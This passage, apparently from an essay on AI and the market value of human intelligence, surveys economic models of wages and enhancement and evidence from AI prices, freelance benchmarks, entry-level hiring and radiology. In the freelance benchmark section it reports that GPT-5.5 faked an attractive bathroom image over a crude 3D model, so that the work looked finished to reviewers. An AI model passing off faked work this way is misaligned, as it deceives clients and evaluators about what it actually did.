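Suppose some treatment raises a person's z from 0.55 to 0.62 when the AI's z is 0.6. The table shows how this changes the person's pay, ignoring the cost of posing problems.

| Situation | Pay before | Pay after | Once the AI passes 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute scarce, working alone | 0.55 | 0.62 | The person keeps the gain |
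| Compute plentiful, AI autonomous | No job | At most 0.1 | The person is out of work again |
| Compute plentiful, person required | About 0.60 | About 0.62 | The AI makes the gain irrelevant |

The 0.1 comes from supporting five agents and raising each one's success rate by 0.02. The job pays little because free agents could already do nearly all of it. A fairly small improvement in the AI would also eliminate it, whereas embryo selection takes about 25 years to produce a worker. Enhancement could keep such a person employed for longer only if it kept raising their knowledge as fast as the AI improved.

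Experts are in a better position while compute is scarce. In the earlier example, raising the expert's knowledge, z, from 0.95 to 0.96 adds 0.05 to their pay because it applies to five agents. If the AI improves to 0.8, the expert can support ten agents. Their pay falls from 1.75 to (10 × 0.95) − (10 × 0.8) = 1.5, but an extra 0.01 of knowledge now adds 0.1. Better AI can therefore lower experts' pay while raising the return on further enhancement.

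All these results assume that one number can describe what a person or machine knows. Real AI systems are stronger than people in some ways and weaker in others, so *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) gives knowledge two dimensions, and a problem may require both. In the paper's main example, the AI tries each problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to a person, who can't always solve them either.

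Suppose the AI solves 50 of 100 problems and passes the other 50 to people, who solve 20, a success rate of 40 per cent. The AI then improves in its weaker dimension and solves another 20 problems, including 5 that people used to solve and 15 that they failed to solve. People now receive 30 problems and solve 15, a success rate of 50 per cent. In this model their pay rises from 0.4 to 0.5, although they work on fewer problems.

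The pair now solves only 15 more problems than the AI alone, down from 20, so people would appear to have become less valuable in experiments that measure only this difference. A shrinking human contribution to the total is therefore weak evidence that pay will fall. The effect reverses if the AI mainly takes over problems that people could solve, as an AI strong in both dimensions eventually would.

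### When physical capacity is the limit

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, and assume in their main case that each needs the other. They do this because thinking is worth less if nobody can act on it. A better recipe, for example, still needs a cook. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they require thought, because someone has to be there.

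A simple formula shows why the returns to intelligence run out:

output = 2 ÷ (1/physical capacity + 1/intelligence).

If intelligence and physical capacity are both 1, output is 1. With ten times as much intelligence, output is 1.82, and with a hundred times as much it is 1.98. Output stays below 2 unless physical capacity grows. In a competitive market, intelligence's share of income falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent and then to 1 per cent. The first tenfold increase cuts the price of each unit of intelligence by about 97 per cent.

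This limits how much AI can increase output, but it makes the commoditisation of thinking worse. What people still earn comes increasingly from physical work or being present. A surgeon might still earn a good living even if the diagnostic part of the job became nearly worthless to an employer.

Moving into physical work doesn't guarantee good pay either. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, automation first raises wages by making the whole economy more productive. Later, wages fall as more people leave the intelligence sector and compete for physical work. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, however, wages rise throughout automation and then level off. More machines, classrooms and other physical capital would help by making physical workers more productive.

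Some of the model's numbers are only illustrative, so it can't predict when wages would peak. It also assumes that robots will remain much harder to improve than software, which is reasonable at present but would fail if AI learned to design and build good robots quickly. The model predicts a steeper fall in wages where people can easily replace physical services with virtual ones, for example by watching a recorded lesson.

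### When machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that machines can eventually do all economically useful work, including physical work, and that compute grows without limit. Wages still don't fall to zero in his model. Every job a person does frees some compute for something else, and the person earns the value of what that compute can produce:

wage = value of a unit of compute × units needed to replace the person.

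If replacing an accountant takes one unit of compute, and that unit could produce £30 worth of goods in an hour, the accountant earns £30 an hour. An enhancement that made the accountant's work take 20 per cent more compute to reproduce would raise the wage to £36.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, and some supplementary work may be left entirely to people. But people can't charge more for that work than the compute to replace them would cost, or machines would do it too.

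Average wages end up higher than before such machines existed, but they stop rising with the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Suppose replacing each of 8 billion people takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 8 × 10²⁶ in total. If the world's computers could perform 10³⁰ operations a second, workers would receive at most about 0.08 per cent of all income. Nearly all the rest would go to the computers' owners.

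Restrepo also assumes that the compute needed to replace each kind of work eventually stops falling. Until then, better programs keep reducing what people can charge. If a new program does the accountant's job with a tenth of the compute, the maximum wage falls from £30 to £3, unless the value of each unit of compute rises enough to offset this.

### Comparative advantage and subsistence

People who doubt that AI will destroy jobs often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by trading even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI agent can write 100 reports or 10 lesson plans in an hour, and a person can write 2 reports or 1 lesson plan. The agent gives up 10 reports for each lesson plan it writes, while the person gives up only 2. Both sides can gain if the person writes lesson plans and the agent writes reports.

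Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage. An agent would have to give up 10 reports to write a lesson plan, so nobody will pay the person more for a plan than those 10 reports would sell for. The person can earn at most £10 an hour if reports sell for £1 each, and 10p if they sell for a penny. Matthew Barnett argues in an essay for Epoch AI that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food.

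His reason for expecting wages to fall is that machines can multiply faster than other things that production needs. In a standard model,

output = technology × labour^a × capital^b × land^c.

The exponents a, b and c show how strongly output depends on each input, and here they add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and AI agents that can replace people in every job increase the labour supply a hundredfold. If nothing else changes, wages fall by 84 per cent because each worker has far less equipment and land (100^−0.4 = 0.16). If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall by only 37 per cent. Technology would then have to become 58 per cent more productive to restore them.

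Barnett thinks improving technology could keep wages from falling for many years after such AI arrives, but not forever. Growth of only 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would make the economy about 10¹²⁹ times as productive, which is probably physically impossible. Once technology stops improving, adding AI agents lowers wages even if capital keeps pace, because the supply of land and energy doesn't grow as fast.

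In the past, wages did not stay below subsistence for long because starvation reduced the number of workers. AI agents don't eat, and they may eventually need less energy than people to do the same work. They could also make food more expensive if their owners wanted farmland for computers. Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

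These are one person's guesses, but the argument exposes a weakness in the more reassuring models. In Restrepo's model, wages stay positive because compute, which includes energy where necessary, can grow without limit and nothing else essential runs out. If land or energy can't keep up, a positive wage may still be too low to live on.

### Whether buyers want a person

Buyers sometimes care whether a human does the work. Imas's *What will be scarce?* uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where human involvement is part of the product's value, including therapy, teaching, hospitality and handmade goods. As AI makes other things cheap, people will have more money left over, and Imas expects them to spend much of it in the relational sector.

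Farming is a precedent. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Food became cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent more of their growing incomes on other things. Imas cites research that attributes over three-quarters of such shifts between industries to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

He also has some experimental evidence from work with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made art by 44 per cent but that of AI-generated art by only 21 per cent. This suggests that people find it harder to see AI-made work as unique. But a finding about art prints may not hold for a whole economy, and people who grow up with AI may feel differently.

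Restrepo doubts that the human touch will protect many jobs. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a much better AI doctor because it wasn't human. This argument is strong for medicine, since parents mainly want the child to recover, but weaker for football, where much of the appeal is watching humans play.

Philip Trammell takes the preference for people seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins by showing that even a mild preference could keep most income in workers' hands. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

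10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1. If both quantities are 1, labour receives about 9 per cent of spending. If K rises to 5, labour receives 52 per cent, and if K rises to 10, it receives 99 per cent. Extra machine-made goods become almost worthless, while human services remain scarce.

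Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero, for several reasons. People want other things that machines can't multiply, such as natural beaches, and things whose value depends on outdoing a rival, such as weapons. Human services take time to enjoy, so someone with much better entertainment at home might refuse even a free concert ticket. The rich can also compete for status by owning more companies than their neighbours, without hiring people for show.

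His most important objection is that the formula keeps the list of machine-made goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their extra money on singers, but people invented cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink has fallen from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth, partly because other companies kept inventing alternatives. AI that can invent new products could keep giving people other things to buy.

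The invention argument is persuasive about labour's share of income, but it doesn't show that workers will be poor. Trammell thinks wages could rise even as their share of the economy vanishes, though he also thinks they could fall to zero. Imas accepts that labour's share may shrink and claims only that it will remain substantial, so the two disagree mostly about how far it will fall.

Even if Imas is right, the relational sector may not reward intelligence. A customer who wants a human waiter is paying for company, and a waiter who scores 15 points higher on an IQ test may be no better at providing it. Enhancement would matter more in contests that people pay to watch. Chess fans still watch human champions although programs play better, so a smarter player could earn more by beating other people. But only a few people can be champions, and if everyone's intelligence rose equally, the ranking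 would not change.

### What a wage leaves out

A wage measures what someone else will pay for a person's thinking, but leaves out what the thinking is worth to that person. Someone who works out what a mortgage contract means can decide whether to sign it, even if no employer would pay for that skill. People also enjoy learning a language or solving a puzzle that a machine could finish in a second. A memory enhancement could be worth having for these reasons even if it didn't raise a person's pay.

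People sometimes need to understand an answer as well as buy it. An AI can explain a medical treatment very cheaply, but a patient who wants to weigh the risks still has to follow the explanation. Cheap machine intelligence may even make the patient's own thinking more valuable, because it provides better information to think about.

Low wages would still matter a great deal. Barnett points out that people whose work earned too little to live on could live well on dividends, government benefits or charity. But they would need to own shares or persuade others to support them, and they would have less bargaining power if nobody needed their work. They would also have less reason to study, since many people learn difficult things partly to get a better job.

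## What prices, pay and hiring show so far

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling very quickly. In November 2026 the best AI agent matched professionals on 41 per cent of a set of freelance projects, up from 2.5 per cent about a year earlier. Pay and employment have changed much less. American employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can help with, but employment of experienced workers in those jobs has not fallen, and base pay has hardly changed. The data suggest that some finished products, and perhaps entry-level work, are becoming commodities, but they do not yet show this for human thinking in general.

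Some measures would move the same way whether AI was turning human thinking into a commodity or mainly augmenting people, so they can't show which is happening.

| Measure | If thinking is becoming a commodity | If AI mainly augments people | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a given AI performance | Falls | Falls | Falling fast, which fits both |
| Projects AI can finish alone | Rise | Stay few | Rising fast, which fits commoditisation |
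| Gaps between workers using AI | Shrink | Shrink or grow | Mixed |
| Jobs AI can help with | Disappear | Hold steady or grow | Fewer for the young, steady for the experienced |
| Pay in those jobs | Falls | Rises | Little change in base pay |
| Extra pay for high test scores | Shrinks | Holds or grows | Unknown since 2022 |

### Cheaper AI and rising bills

AI companies charge by the token, which is often a short word or part of a longer one. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher on a set of PhD-level science questions for 12 cents per million, a roughly 300-fold drop in 21 months. Epoch AI fitted trends to many such comparisons and found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The data end in early 2025 and the steepest falls came in the final year, so they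 may not have lasted.

The fall in token prices also overstates how much cheaper answers have become, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If tokens become ten times cheaper but an answer takes four times as many, the answer is only 2.5 times cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) accounted for this by measuring the cost of running whole tests. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

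A customer who is satisfied with last year's performance pays much less, but one who always wants the best model may pay more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

Business customers are increasingly choosing the first option. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell by 41 per cent, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Some of the fall came from price cuts and some from customers switching to simpler models. But tokens are not yet as interchangeable as wheat. If they were, Anthropic would struggle to sell them at an average of 90 cents while OpenAI's average was 48,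 though part of that gap may reflect which models each company's customers chose.

Total spending can rise while prices fall if usage grows enough. After the drop from $1.15 to 68 cents, a business would have to use 69 per cent more tokens to spend as much as before. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that usage has surged but spending has slowed sharply, most of all at the companies that use AI most. The AI industry itself shows no such slowdown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about once a month. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

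Phillips also points out that AI chip rental prices have risen this year while token prices have fallen. This suggests that compute is still scarce. In Garicano's model, people who know less than the AI can still earn a wage as long as compute is scarce.

### Finished projects

Cheap tokens would not make human work a commodity if buyers still needed a person to turn the tokens into something useful. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can do the whole job. It uses 240 projects, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis, mostly collected from freelancers who had already done them for pay. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but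 a few large ones pulled the averages up to 29 hours and $633.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of the next-best models in the comparison on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Its list price was 20 per cent lower than its predecessor's.

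An increase of this size can change what a client should do. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. Suppose a client always spends the full $150 on an AI attempt, and pays a freelancer the average $633 if it fails. With a success rate of 15.8 per cent, the expected cost is

$150 + 0.842 × $633 = $683,

so the client should just hire the freelancer. At 41.3 per cent, the expected cost is $522, and trying the AI first saves about 18 per cent. The break-even success rate is 150 ÷ 633, or about 24 per cent. The best AI agent therefore seems to have gone from a waste of the average client's money to a modest saving within a few months.

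This calculation assumes that the client can tell for free whether the AI has failed, which is often untrue. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and found that it accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 per cent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the crude 3D model behind it. Floor plans have no standard grades like those that let merchants trade wheat without inspecting every sack, so a buyer may reasonably pay extra for a supplier with a good reputation, human or otherwise.

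Mazeika and colleagues' index also excludes physical jobs, projects that required talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. A score of 41.3 per cent therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3 per cent of all remote work, let alone all work. The score also can't be converted into a time horizon like METR's, because projects that took people longer were no harder for the AI.

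Freelancers felt some effects long before AI could finish many of these projects. *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) cites a study of more than three million job postings on a freelancing site. Within months of ChatGPT's release, demand for translation into Western European languages fell by about 30 per cent, and demand for routine web copy such as "About Us" pages fell by half. Another analysis found that the most experienced and expensive freelancers suffered at least as much as the rest. This is close to what we would expect from the commoditisation argument, which holds that higher quality earns little extra once a cheap version is good enough.

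### Whether AI helps novices or experts more

The best-known evidence that AI narrows productivity gaps between workers comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's (2025) study of 5,179 customer-support agents. An AI assistant suggested replies while the agents chatted with customers. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* (An, 2025) reports that productivity rose by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among the least skilled agents, while the best agents hardly improved.

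These results fit both augmentation and commoditisation. The agents did better with AI than without it, and novices improved most. But the assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, so it could pass their methods on to everyone else. This made the best agents' skill less rare, and they were not necessarily paid for it.

In other studies, stronger workers gained more. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser in a randomised trial. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15 per cent better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse. Senior patent lawyers also gained more than juniors in the experiment Yao describes.

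An proposes that task complexity explains the difference. On routine tasks, AI lifts novices to a competent standard that experts have already reached. On complex tasks, the user has to ask the right question, notice plausible mistakes and guide the AI to a better answer, and experts are more skilled at all three. Chatbots' tendency to agree with their users widens the gap, because a chatbot that accepts an expert's corrections may also accept a novice's misunderstandings, which can make its answer worse.

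This is a sensible hypothesis, and the Kenyan result fits it, since running a business is very open-ended work. But An's own evidence is limited. He informally observed 10 to 20 colleagues at one software company, and he treats what he saw as a source of ideas to test. Some of the research he cites doesn't support him either. In one experiment, experts produced better work with AI than novices did, but they would presumably have done better without it too. In another, by METR, experienced programmers took longer with AI, so it hardly shows that AI amplifies expertise.

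An also argues that as AI takes over routine work, the most valuable tasks will always be ones where human expertise decides the outcome. If so, commoditisation would keep spreading to more valuable work without ever reaching the most valuable. But this assumes that people can keep pace with machines, which is the main question, and AI's progress on the freelance projects gives some reason to doubt that they can.

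### Fewer first jobs

Employers seem to be hiring fewer novices, though they might be expected to hire more if AI lets a novice do an experienced worker's job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could help with and divided them into five groups.

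Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent.

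The shortfall came from less hiring, not more departures. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially among older workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with tasks they still do themselves. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI is better at reproducing what people learn from textbooks than what they learn on the job, which would put recent graduates at a disadvantage.

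AI can reduce the number of jobs for the workers it makes more productive, even if it helps novices most. Suppose it lets every new support agent handle 34 per cent more chats. If demand stays the same, the company needs only about 75 agents where it used to need 100 (100 ÷ 1.34). It will need more than 100 only if cheaper support raises demand by more than 34 per cent.

The payroll study can't show that AI caused the gap. Critics have suggested that higher interest rates caused it, since they may have hit some of the same industries. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that rates affect employment overall but don't explain the unusually large fall in entry-level hiring. The gap has also kept widening since rates peaked, and it remains after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

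Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. In a related comparison, jobs for young workers grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees cuts this gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work too cuts it to 8, which is no longer statistically significant. Young graduates may have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is especially good at the kind of work graduates do, so adjusting for education might also remove part of AI's real effect.

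Other researchers have found that exposed and less exposed jobs followed different trends before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's data, which overrepresents large firms, than in national surveys. AI seems more likely than not to explain some of the shortfall, but the share could be small.

The commoditisation argument is about prices, but base pay in exposed jobs has not fallen relative to pay elsewhere. Employers rarely cut salaries, so they may respond to cheaper alternatives by hiring fewer people first. The people they do hire may also be more able than earlier recruits, which would hide a fall in pay for a given level of ability. The figures exclude bonuses and share awards.

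### Why radiologists are still in demand

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than radiologists could. Within a few years, AI systems matched specialists on some kinds of image. Yet in 2025 American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015, according to an article by Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*. Prices rose by roughly 36 per cent over the same period, so the real increase in pay was about 9 per cent.

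One reason is that radiologists do much more than read images. In a study that Mousa cites, reading took up 36 per cent of their time, and the rest went on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Even if AI did all the reading instantly, a radiologist could do only about 1.6 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.64). Faster and cheaper scans may also lead doctors to order more of them.

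Law and insurance also matter. Most approved systems assist a doctor instead of replacing one, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone, so a hospital that removed the radiologist would have to carry that risk itself. Garicano used radiology as his example of work in which AI still needs a person.

Radiology is good evidence that AI matching people at a profession's best-known task doesn't automatically lower the profession's pay. It is weaker evidence that AI raised radiologists' pay, because an ageing population that needs more scans and a limited number of training places may also have raised it. Radiologists would also lose much of their protection from AI competition if regulators and insurers came to trust software that worked alone.

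### Extra pay for high test scores

How much more people with high test scores earn is the most direct check on whether intelligence is losing its market value. Hanushek and colleagues (2015) compared workers in more than 20 countries and found that a numeracy score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18 per cent higher pay, or 28 per cent in the United States. If IQ were related to pay in the same way, the 7-point gain predicted from embryo selection would be worth roughly 8 per cent more pay (18 × 7 ÷ 15). The true effect is probably smaller, since people with high scores also tend to have better-educated parents and more schooling.

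The wage premium for cognitive skill was falling before today's chatbots existed. Castex and Dechter (2014) compared two generations of young Americans and found that cognitive test scores had a 30 to 50 per cent larger effect on wages in the 1980s than in the 2000s. A further decline after 2022 would therefore not by itself show that AI was responsible.

The international survey behind the 18 per cent figure held its second round of interviews in 2022 and 2023, when few employers had made much use of chatbots. A proper test of how AI affects the pay premium for higher scores would need recent pay records for people whose scores are already known, such as the Norwegian conscripts. If thinking is becoming a commodity, the premium should shrink first in occupations where AI can finish the work alone. If AI mainly amplifies ability, the premium should grow in occupations where people still direct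 the AI.
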